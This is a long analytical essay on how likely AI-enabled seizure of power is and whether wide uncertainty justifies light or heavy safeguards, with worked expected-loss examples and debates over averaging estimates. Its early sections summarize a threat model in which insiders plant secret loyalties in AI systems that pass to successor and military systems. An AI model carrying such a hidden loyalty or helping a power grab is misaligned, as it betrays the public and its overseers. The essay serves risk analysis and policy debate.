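# Does a very uncertain probability of AI-enabled seizure of power still justify prioritizing safeguards?

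## Why do estimates of AI-enabled seizure differ so much, and can the spread be narrowed?

AI-enabled seizure of power ("seizure" for short) is the use of advanced AI by one person or a small group to take and keep control of one or more states, in violation of those states' own rules. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, senior military officers and the heads of AI companies. Seizure differs from AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend), rather than any human, end up in control. Nobody has yet carried out a seizure. Guesses at its probability range from about one in five down to figures that sceptics describe only as very small. Governments and AI companies have to decide about safeguards in the meantime.

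The fullest account of how AI could enable a seizure of power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research group that works on AI strategy. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and the report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. First, a leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Second, someone inside an AI company could build systems that appear to serve the law but are secretly loyal to that person. Because AI systems will help design their successors, this loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach military systems. Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks and plan better than everyone else.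 Such exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to hide. All three routes require AI that beats top human experts at the relevant work, and the first two also require armies and governments to deploy such systems.

Some bad outcomes fall outside this definition. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, treats power grabs as one cause of a wider problem, in which a few people make all the important decisions. This could also happen because those people became enormously rich, or because everyone else lost the ability to follow events. Neither has to involve breaking a rule, so an estimate for the wider problem should be higher than an estimate for seizure.

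### Which past cases count?

To estimate the probability of something that has never happened, forecasters usually look at how often things went wrong in a set of similar past events, called a reference class. But every event belongs to many reference classes. An insurer estimating the chance that a man of sixty will die within ten years could use the death rate for men of sixty, for smokers, or for smokers who run marathons, and each rate is different. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because it contains only the man himself and so includes no past deaths from which to calculate a rate.

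Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that some form of it arises for every account of probability with enough content to guide action, although people used to see it as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek's remedy is to treat all probability as conditional. A man has one probability of death given that he is sixty and another given that he is sixty and smokes, and there is no further fact about what his probability "really" is. This resolves the metaphysical problem, but Hájek concedes that the practical one remains, because someone who has to act must still choose which condition to act on.

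For seizure, the choice of reference class makes an enormous difference, as some illustrative round numbers show. Coups in mature democracies almost never happen, according to 80,000 Hours. Suppose there were none in thirty countries over seventy years, or 2,100 country-years. A common rule for events that have not happened yet is to add half an event to the count and one to the number of trials, which gives 0.5/2,101, or about 0.024% a year. If we count all countries instead, and two out of two hundred have a coup in a typical year, the rate is 1%, about forty times higher. For slides into autocracy, we can use a forecast instead of a count. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, as reported in *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025). That works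 out to roughly 6% a year, about 250 times the rate for coups in mature democracies.

None of these is a mistake, since an ambitious leader with loyal AI could plausibly act like a general who sends battalions to the radio station or like a president who packs the courts over a decade. It is also unclear which class the United States belongs to. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, discusses the country under the heading "The Most Dramatic Decline in American History". Classifying it as a mature democracy gives a starting estimate near zero, while classifying it as a democracy already in decline gives one of several percent, before any consideration of AI.

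### How people arrived at their numbers

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, "but it's very made up", and said his figure for AI takeover was about the same. He thought it likely that few companies will build the most advanced systems, that their chief executives face few effective checks, and that the government could take a good deal of control over those systems if it tried. He found two further steps doubtful and gave each about a 40% chance. The first is that an executive does something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world has put checks in place. The second is that the plan works technically, in a military made up of hundreds of different systems that other people have designed and inspected.

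Two steps of 40% multiply to 16%, and the other conditions, which are likely but not certain, bring the product down towards 10%. Davidson then added that this calculation roughly covered the company route, that a head of state could also seize power, and that perhaps the two probabilities should be added. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the total would be 19%. A consideration that occurred to him while he was giving the estimate therefore nearly doubles it. Davidson was candid about what kind of number it was, but the size of the change suggests that nobody should hold the estimate firmly.

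Other people who take the risk seriously give similar estimates. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reported guesses from members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over first, and higher if small cabals are included. Their guesses differ by a factor of ten even though they are colleagues who work on the same scenarios.

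Sceptics tend to start from a different reference class. For the company route, the blogger Scott Alexander uses corporate crime, whereas Davidson reasons more from coups and the weakness of checks on founders. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander tried to imagine the company route in detail and couldn't come up with a coherent scenario. It needs the chief executive, members of the alignment team and the security staff to conspire, which he compared to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare and difficult. He found the government route scarier, though he thought the American public would have many chances to notice and stop it.

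People who agree on how much AI raises the odds of a seizure can still reach very different estimates if they start from different odds. One reader who replied to *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong guessed, with low confidence, that subtle political manipulation by a loyal AI could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. The reader thought the odds without it were so small that success would still be unlikely. A person who accepts the factor of ten and starts at one in 10,000 ends at about one in 1,000, while a person who starts at one in 100 ends at about one in 11, so their estimates remain almost a hundredfold apart.

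The most systematic use of reference classes concerns AI takeover and its consequences, so it applies to seizure only by analogy. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathered many classes and estimated what each implies about the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. If AI resembles the arrival of a much more intelligent species, the weighted average chance of extinction is 6.69%, whereas if it resembles other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, the average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower.

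Much of the variation comes from seemingly technical choices about how to average and how to count cases. For the intelligent-species class, using a geometric average instead of an ordinary one lowers the estimate from 6.69% to 0.52%. For the class of threatening inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, Freitas-Groff used the same half-an-event rule as above, and the result depends on how finely the inventions are divided. Counting eighty separate inventions gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, while grouping the same inventions into seven broad kinds gives 0.5/8, or about 6%. His own figures for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%.

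Freitas-Groff called the work rough and warned against treating it as definitive. He also addressed the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", with each side citing the class it prefers. He answered that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That seems right and useful, but identifying the source of the disagreement does little to settle it.

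Nobody appears to have asked a large panel of forecasters how likely seizure itself is. The closest survey from 2026 is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and ran from May 19 to June 10. Experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian on a standard democracy index in 2040. Two do now, China and Russia. The median expert expected that number to stay roughly the same, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight large democracies would join them if AI progress is rapid. This is a forecast of democratic decline, and a country can fall below the index's threshold without any small group seizing power. In a separate survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026), many feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. That concern is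 close to seizure, but the survey result doesn't include a probability.

### What could narrow the spread in time?

Some of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Davidson was talking about the United States and gave no date. The AI Futures Project was guessing about a single kind of culprit, in futures without AI takeover. The panel was counting countries on an index. Agreeing on a definition and a deadline would bring some of these figures closer together and take almost no effort. The remaining differences come from missing data, disagreement about which reference class is right, and doubt about whether any reference class applies.

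Missing data is the most tractable of these. High and low estimates differ partly over ordinary facts that nobody knows yet: how fast AI will improve, whether one developer will pull far ahead, whose orders the first fully autonomous military units will follow, and whether auditors can find a secret loyalty that a skilled team has hidden. Some evidence on these points does emerge. In June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. That fits Davidson's guess that a government could control the use of advanced systems if it tried. But it is far less extreme than a president keeping the best systems for personal use, so it should change a reasonable estimate only very slightly.

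Bigger discoveries would change estimates more, and the same survey gives a rough idea of how much. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid. That is a different risk, but if estimates of seizure respond similarly, learning the pace of AI progress, probably the most important single fact in the dispute, would change them about fivefold, far less than the hundredfold or greater spread between them.

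Timing makes the spread harder to narrow. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, and that preparation must therefore start well before then. But the most informative evidence, such as how loyal military systems behave in a constitutional crisis, will arrive at about that time or later. Tests on deliberately compromised models could come sooner and seem the best hope of learning about secret loyalties early, but they would reveal little about what presidents and generals will do.

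Data does much less to resolve disagreement about which reference class to use. Alexander and Davidson could agree on every recorded coup and corporate scandal and still reach different estimates, because they disagree about which of the two records to consult. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who predicts many probabilities at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A weather service, for example, makes thousands of forecasts and can learn which classes produced accurate ones. AI-enabled seizure is a single case, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about it may have no chance to recalibrate.

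Splitting the event into steps helps a little. Corporate conspiracies are a decent guide to whether staff will go along with a chief executive, and the record of elected leaders who dismantled their own constitutions is a decent guide to another step. But small differences multiply across steps. Suppose two people agree that a seizure requires five steps, but one gives each step a 50% chance and the other gives each 15%. The first puts the overall probability at about 3% and the second at about 0.008%, a roughly four-hundredfold gap, even though their estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of four.

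Past coups may also be no guide to AI-enabled seizure. *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh that Davidson and Filan drew on in their conversation, argues that a military coup succeeds by making soldiers believe it has already succeeded. Few soldiers want a bloodbath, so they side with whoever seems likely to win. Soldiers are also part of the society around them. In Ghana, for example, a military regime met such broad discontent that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one. An army of machines might have neither of these features. The historical rate of coups measures how often people managed to win over other people, a step that a ruler with a loyal automated workforce could skip.

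This could make seizure harder as well as easier, although writers on the subject mostly stress the ways it could become easier. Machines that reliably obeyed the law would be harder to bluff than frightened conscripts, and a minority could no longer win just by taking over the radio. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that modern democracy rests on an unusual set of conditions that may not last. If they don't, the long record of stability in mature democracies will be a poor guide to the risk. Counting past cases can't show whether these conditions will last, and the decisive evidence will come only once AI systems already do the work of soldiers and officials.

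Calling the spread irreducible therefore means that the evidence people can get before they have to decide will not narrow the range enough to settle the decision. The probability may still be knowable in principle, and some estimates may still be better than others. How much narrowing is enough depends on the decision. Ruling out every probability below 0.1% would be real progress, but it would change nothing for a safeguard that is worth adopting only above 1%. The spread could also turn out to be reducible, for instance if AI progress stalled for a decade and gave everyone more time to gather evidence. On present evidence, a hundredfold spread will probably last until the first important choices are due, mainly because so much of it comes from the choice of reference class.

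### A running example

A small numerical example shows how such a spread can affect a decision. All of its numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose the probability of seizure is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, with equal weight on each. This is a wide prior, meaning that the probabilities considered before seeing evidence specific to the case span several powers of ten. The 10% figure is Davidson's, and 0.01% is roughly where someone who thinks mainly of coups in mature democracies might start. Suppose also that the loss from seizure is 1,000 units. The units are arbitrary because only the relative sizes of losses matter.

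There are three options. Doing nothing costs 0. A light package of safeguards costs 1 and cuts the probability of seizure by a fifth. It might include audits for secret loyalties and rules against helping with coups. A heavy restriction costs 25 and cuts the probability by three fifths. It might keep fully autonomous systems out of the armed forces. The table shows the probability of seizure that remains under each option.

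| Doing nothing (cost 0) | Light package (cost 1) | Heavy restriction (cost 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |

The expected loss of an option is the loss from a seizure multiplied by the probability of seizure that remains under that option, plus any loss the option itself causes. In the 1% row, the expected loss is 10 units for doing nothing, 8 + 1 = 9 for the light package, and 4 + 25 = 29 for the heavy restriction.

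The example makes three important simplifications. It assumes that each safeguard is certain to lower the risk, and by the same proportion in every row, but a real safeguard might work only where the danger was already small, or might backfire. It treats all seizures as equally bad, though losing the world permanently would be much worse than losing a small state for ten years. It also gives every row a weight of one quarter, which suits someone who has examined the reference classes and found no good reason to prefer any of them. Expert disagreement across three orders of magnitude doesn't require equal weights, and someone who trusts one class can put nearly all the weight on one row.

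## Does averaging over a wide prior justify acting?

One response to the spread of estimates is that nobody needs to narrow it. A decision-maker who can't tell whether the probability of seizure is 0.01% or 10% can average over the possibilities and act on the average. The argument has four steps:

1. List the probabilities of seizure that seem possible, and give each a weight according to how plausible it is.
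2. Use those weights to average them into a single probability.
3. Work out the expected loss of each option at that probability.
4. Choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

A seizure of power would be so bad that a cheap safeguard can be worth its cost even when the prior puts most of its weight on low probabilities. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Step 2 is more controversial because two reasonable ways of averaging the same numbers can lead to opposite decisions.

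### How likely must a seizure be?

Suppose a seizure has probability p and would cause a loss L. A safeguard costs c and removes a share r of the risk. The expected loss is pL for doing nothing and c + p(1 − r)L for adopting the safeguard. The safeguard is therefore worth having if the loss it prevents on average, prL, is greater than c. Dividing by rL gives the threshold probability, above which the safeguard is worth its cost:

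threshold probability = c / (L × r)

In the running example, the light package costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, so its threshold is 1 / (1,000 × 0.2), or 0.5%. Compared with the light package, the heavy restriction costs 24 units more and removes a further two fifths of the original risk, so its threshold is 24 / (1,000 × 0.4), or 6%. The heavy restriction becomes better than doing nothing at about 4.2%, but the light package is better than both between 4.2% and 6%. At 5%, for example, the expected losses are 50 for doing nothing, 41 for the light package and 45 for the heavy restriction.

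In the example, someone sure of 0.01% or 0.1% should therefore do nothing, someone sure of 1% should adopt the light package, and someone sure of 10% should adopt the heavy restriction. The thresholds also depend on how bad a seizure would be. If the loss were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, they would fall to 0.05% and 0.6%, so two people who agree on the probability could still disagree about what to do if they disagree about the size of the loss.

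### Two ways to average

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% is 2.8%. This is between 0.5% and 6%, so the light package is best. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers' product, is 0.3%. This is below 0.5%, so doing nothing is best.

The four separate values are a crude description of someone's uncertainty, and a smoother one would let the probability be anything from 0.01% to 10%. A log-uniform prior does this while giving equal weight to each tenfold step, so that the true value is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. For a range from a to b, the arithmetic mean of such a prior is

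mean = (b − a) / ln(b / a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the fact that the density at p is 1 / (p × ln(b/a)). Multiplying by p to get the mean cancels the p, leaving a constant to add up over a range of width b − a. Here the result is 0.0999 / 6.91, or 1.4%. That is about half the mean of the four values, because the smooth prior spreads its top third of weight between 1% and 10% instead of putting a full quarter on 10% itself. The decision is the same, as the expected losses show.

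| Probability used | Doing nothing | Light package | Heavy restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the four values (2.8%) | 27.8 | 23.2 | 36.1 |
| Arithmetic mean of the log-uniform prior (1.4%) | 14.5 | 12.6 | 30.8 |
| Geometric mean of the four values (0.3%) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 26.3 |

A person who doesn't know which of several probabilities is correct should use the arithmetic mean. If 40,000 worlds like ours were split into four groups of 10,000, with seizure probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, we would expect 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 seizures in the four groups, or 1,111 in total. That is 2.8% of the worlds, so someone who has no idea which group their world belongs to faces a 2.8% chance of seizure. The geometric mean would imply only about 126 seizures.

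This is an instance of the law of total probability. If exactly one of several hypotheses is true, we get the probability of seizure by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of seizure if it is true, then adding the results. The law follows from the basic rules of probability, so anyone who accepts those rules and has assigned probabilities to the hypotheses is committed to this average.

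Across the same 40,000 worlds, the light package would prevent about 222 seizures, saving 222,000 units at a cost of 40,000. But 200 of those 222 seizures are in the worlds where the probability was 10%. In the 20,000 safest worlds, the package would cost 20,000 units and prevent about two seizures, saving roughly 2,000. Most of the case for the package therefore depends on a possibility that the person adopting it thinks is probably false. That isn't irrational, since people buy fire insurance on the same basis, but it makes the top of the probability range matter much more than the bottom.

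Under the log-uniform prior, lowering the top of the range from 10% to 1% reduces the mean to about 0.2%, and the light package is no longer worth its cost. For a change to the bottom of the range to make the package not worth its cost, the bottom would have to fall from 0.01% (one in 10,000) to about one in five billion. Arguing that seizure might be even less likely than 0.01% will therefore barely affect the decision, but showing that its probability can't be anywhere near 10% may reverse it.

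### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

The best-known attempt to show that averages mislead people about AI risk uses a method from research on extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations, even though the galaxy has so many stars that they seem almost certain to exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle arises because people use single best guesses for quantities they know very little about.

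In Sandberg and colleagues' simplest example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is negligible. But if a computer draws each factor at random, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny. Sandberg and colleagues also drew factors at random from published estimates. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but also a roughly 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

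In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow (2022) applied the same method to AI takeover. He used Joe Carlsmith's model, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, including whether safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a power-seeking AI system could go on to disempower humanity. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, assuming that the earlier steps had happened and that someone had built artificial general intelligence. The average answer for each step ranged from 57% to 97%. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%, close to the average answer of 23.2% when he asked directly about the whole catastrophe.

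Froolow then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged. His headline figure, 1.6%, was the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.7%.

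Several readers replied that 9.7% should have been the headline figure. One pointed out that in 7.6% of the simulated cases the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. Another described a game with two coins, which you win if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. But the geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of only about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

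These objections seem to rule out using 1.6% to calculate expected losses. The Fermi case is different because it asks how likely the galaxy is to be empty, which a large average number of civilisations doesn't settle. Drawing the nine factors at random leaves the average at 100 civilisations and changes only the distribution around that average. With seizure or takeover, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, and the expected loss is proportional to it. Only the arithmetic mean of that probability therefore matters when choosing among a fixed set of options, however lopsided its distribution.

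Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, which he thought suitable for combining forecasts. His main point was about the distribution, and he thought people should stop relying on any single summary figure. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, he argued, preparing for a middling risk suits neither case, and the priority should be to find out which case we are in. He compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. If a builder then tells the buyer that the risk is 50% for houses wired by a certain bad electrician and about 1% for others, the sensible response is to find out who did the wiring.

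That is a good point about research, and the running example shows roughly how much the research could be worth. If someone could learn the true probability before choosing, they would do nothing in the two lowest cases, adopt the light package at 1% and the heavy restriction at 10%. Their expected loss would fall from 23.2 to 18.8, so perfect information would be worth 4.4 units, more than four times the cost of the light package. But if nobody can learn the true probability before the decision is due, the distribution gives no reason to depart from the option that is best on average. Froolow himself thought most measures that were cost-effective before his analysis would remain so at 1.6%.

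A better objection to Froolow's numbers is that he mixed different respondents' answers at random, which treats the answers to the six questions as unrelated. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. When he multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to about 17%. He accepted that correlation between answers was the method's most serious weakness, but he thought it was too small in his data to overturn the general result.

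For seizure, the same choice could reverse the decision. The two people from the earlier example split a seizure into five steps, and one gave each step a 50% chance while the other gave each 15%. Their overall estimates average 1.6%, so someone who trusts them equally should adopt the light package. If we instead average their estimates for each step, every step gets 32.5%, the overall probability is 0.36%, and doing nothing is best. The first method is right if one of them has a broadly correct picture and the other doesn't, and the second is right if each step is a separate question on which either might be correct. The first seems closer to the truth for seizure, because a single fact, such as AI removing the need for human cooperation, would make several steps easier at once.

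### Hypotheses and experts

The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining the opinions of several experts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the probability of the same event at 1% and 10%, and recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2%. The ordinary average is clearly right if one expert is correct and you don't know which, because the two estimates are then competing hypotheses, like the kinds of world above.

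Usually, though, each expert has some information and some error. Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) explained in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random errors near 0 or 1 then tend to push the ordinary average towards 50%, because probabilities can't go beyond those limits. A forecaster whose considered view is 0.1% might carelessly answer 2%, but can't err as far in the other direction. Averaging many such forecasts will therefore exaggerate the chance of a rare event. According to Baron and colleagues, the median avoids this problem, and the average of the log odds arguably does too.

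There is some evidence that the choice of averaging method matters in practice. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of forecasters' odds did slightly better than the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122. (The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.) But 850 questions are far too few to show which method is better at telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is the kind of difference at issue here.

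Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts combine their opinions before or after taking new evidence into account, provided they agree on how strongly that evidence should change their odds. Its drawback is that one extreme sceptic can largely determine the result, and an expert who says exactly zero makes the combined figure zero whatever the others think. With the arithmetic mean, a single high estimate can have too much influence. If one expert in ten puts the probability of seizure at 50%, the average is at least 5%, ten times the threshold for the light package, even if the other nine think seizure impossible.

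How to average the four numbers in the running example therefore depends on what they represent. If they are competing hypotheses about which reference class is the right guide, their average is 2.8%. If they are the considered opinions of four equally good forecasters who have each seen different evidence, 0.3% could be a sensible combined estimate, and the light package would not be worth its cost. Real estimates are a mixture of the two. Davidson's 10%, for example, reflects both a view about which comparisons matter and much personal guesswork. Treating the numbers mainly as competing hypotheses seems more reasonable because so much of the disagreement about seizure comes from the choice of reference class, but this is a judgement that can't be derived from the arithmetic.

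The two methods can also work together. One of Froolow's critics suggested using the geometric mean of odds to combine the experts' opinions on each ingredient, working out what the remaining uncertainty implies for the overall risk, and taking the arithmetic mean of the result. Whatever method someone uses to form their beliefs, they should still weigh the remaining possibilities in the ordinary way when they decide what to do.

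### How much of the reference-class dispute remains?

Someone who favours one reference class will reject equal weights, so we can instead ask how much weight the highest value needs for the overall probability to reach 0.5%, the threshold for the light package. Suppose the 10% value has weight w and the other three share the rest equally. Those three average 0.37%, so the overall probability is 10% × w + 0.37% × (1 − w), which reaches 0.5% when w is about 1.4%. The light package is therefore justified if we give about a 1.4% chance to the hypothesis that the probability of seizure is 10%.

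The result is fairly robust to how the rest of the weight is distributed. Putting all of it on 0.01% raises the figure from 1.4% to about 5%. So a person who thinks the record of coups in mature democracies is very probably the right guide should still adopt the light package, unless they are at least 95% sure of that. Such confidence is hard to defend, since AI might remove the obstacles that made those coups so rare. People who disagree about which reference class is best can therefore still agree to adopt the light package.

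The heavy restriction is justified only if the overall probability reaches 6%, which requires giving the 10% value about 58% of the weight, more than all the alternatives combined. Someone who does this has effectively chosen a side in the reference-class dispute. A wide prior therefore supports light safeguards much more strongly than heavy ones. Anyone who defends a heavy restriction by appealing to uncertainty alone is probably relying on a high estimate, which they should defend openly.

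Even the case for the light package depends heavily on whether a figure near 10% belongs on the list. If we remove 10%, so that 1% is the highest value left, then 1% needs about 47% of the weight to justify the package, again with the other values weighted equally. One reason to include 10% is that Davidson reached it by reasoning that others can inspect. Members of the AI Futures Project also gave guesses above and below it for chief executives alone. But all of these people have chosen to work on AI risk and could share the same mistakes.

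A weight of 1.4% is also hard to interpret in practice. Few people can tell whether they believe something with 1% or 3% confidence, and anyone with a frightening story could ask for a similar weight. This invites comparison with Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss determines the choice. Some people respond by shrinking weakly supported estimates before using them, while others prefer decision rules that need no weights.

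### Does a one per cent chance warrant caution?

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar argument without choosing a prior. He asks whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable. His argument concerns AI risk in general, including extinction and the gradual disempowerment of humanity, but the same reasoning applies equally well to an AI-enabled seizure of power.

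Chappell starts from the claim that humanity will sooner or later develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that a reasonable person should assign at least a 1% chance to this happening within five years. We can't be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards, he says, and even slower progress could gradually leave people without power. He adds that we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and that a risk is credible enough if there is a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but leaves open what those measures should be.

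This is effectively a threshold argument with a 1% threshold. But the 1% is the chance that the dangerous technology arrives, and the chance of catastrophe could be much lower. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of leading to a seizure, the probability of seizure by that route would be 0.1%, which is too low to justify even the light package in the running example. Chappell's principle seems right for measures as small as looking into the problem, but larger measures require a comparison of costs and benefits, which he deliberately leaves out.

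Some people who replied to Chappell rejected his 1% figure. One argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far lower, and that progress in language models was no evidence to the contrary because those models lacked abilities that general intelligence would need. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and in which some experts take the possibility seriously, than in one chosen at random. He also distinguished claiming that something will happen from claiming that it has a credible chance of happening. Another reader objected that such small probabilities are impossible to check, since ten years without superintelligence would be compatible with an estimate of either 2% or 0.002%.

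According to a further reply, the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, which is too low to make the matter urgent. Someone who was sure that the probability of seizure was equally low would reject the light package. But someone who gave 5% of the weight to a probability of 10%, and the rest to one in ten million, would still reach the 0.5% threshold. Rejecting the package therefore requires both a very low best guess and high confidence that the much higher estimates are wrong.

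The strongest objections to the expected-value argument are about whether precautions work. The reader who rejected Chappell's 1% added that AI risk is no longer neglected, since companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to judge the second claim. Both objections concern r, the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, which will be small if other people have already taken the most useful steps or if the safeguard addresses the wrong problem. If the light package removed 2% of the risk instead of 20%, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and the average probability of 2.8% would no longer justify it. The package has to remove at least 3.6% of the risk to be justified at that average, and a wide prior over the probability of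 seizure gives no reason to think it does.

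## When should a large expected loss be distrusted?

The case for the light package rests on multiplying a probability that nobody can measure by a very large loss. Critics distrust such calculations for two reasons. First, a large enough loss makes even a tiny probability decisive, so whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument. Second, rough estimates contain large errors, which people should correct for before they multiply. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to the running example, but the second can reverse its result.

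### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss from believing. Pascal's mugging is a modern variant with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. You think this almost certainly won't happen, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value.

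*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), describes the same pattern in arguments about AI. Some people regard human extinction as unfathomably bad because it would also prevent all future lives. Multiplying a loss that large by any nonzero probability always makes preventing extinction the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the problem remains even if we leave future lives out. With billions of people at risk, they say, even a 1% chance of catastrophe would imply far higher spending and perhaps a halt to AI development.

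In their second point, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether anyone can justify the estimate of a 1% chance that billions of people would die. If the chance really were 1%, drastic measures could well be reasonable. Their objection has little to do with Pascal, because it would stand even if the stakes were modest.

### Is it wrong to gamble on a tiny chance?

Philosophers call the willingness to take gambles like the mugging fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is so valuable that this chance of winning it is better than a modest benefit for certain. In the paper's main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life, or to speculative research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value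 favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Most people find that absurd, and Wilkinson says he shares that intuition.

He defends it anyway, because the alternatives also have strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate this with a story about a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 0.999 squared, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 swaps he holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

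Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choice leads to one of three unattractive conclusions. Under a reckless theory, the man should take every swap. Under a timid theory, he may refuse one of them, even though the prize could grow without limit and the chance would barely fall. The third conclusion is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

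A natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to believe about bad outcomes, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must also let their choices depend on events that those choices can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He concedes, though, that someone could accept timidity as a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism. Both views have implications that are hard to accept, so a case for safeguards is much stronger if it doesn't depend on fanaticism being true.

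### Does the case for safeguards need tiny probabilities?

The case for the light package fails if the probability of a seizure of power is below 0.5%, because the loss is a finite 1,000 units. A mugger's demand has no such threshold, because he can always offset a lower probability by claiming more victims.

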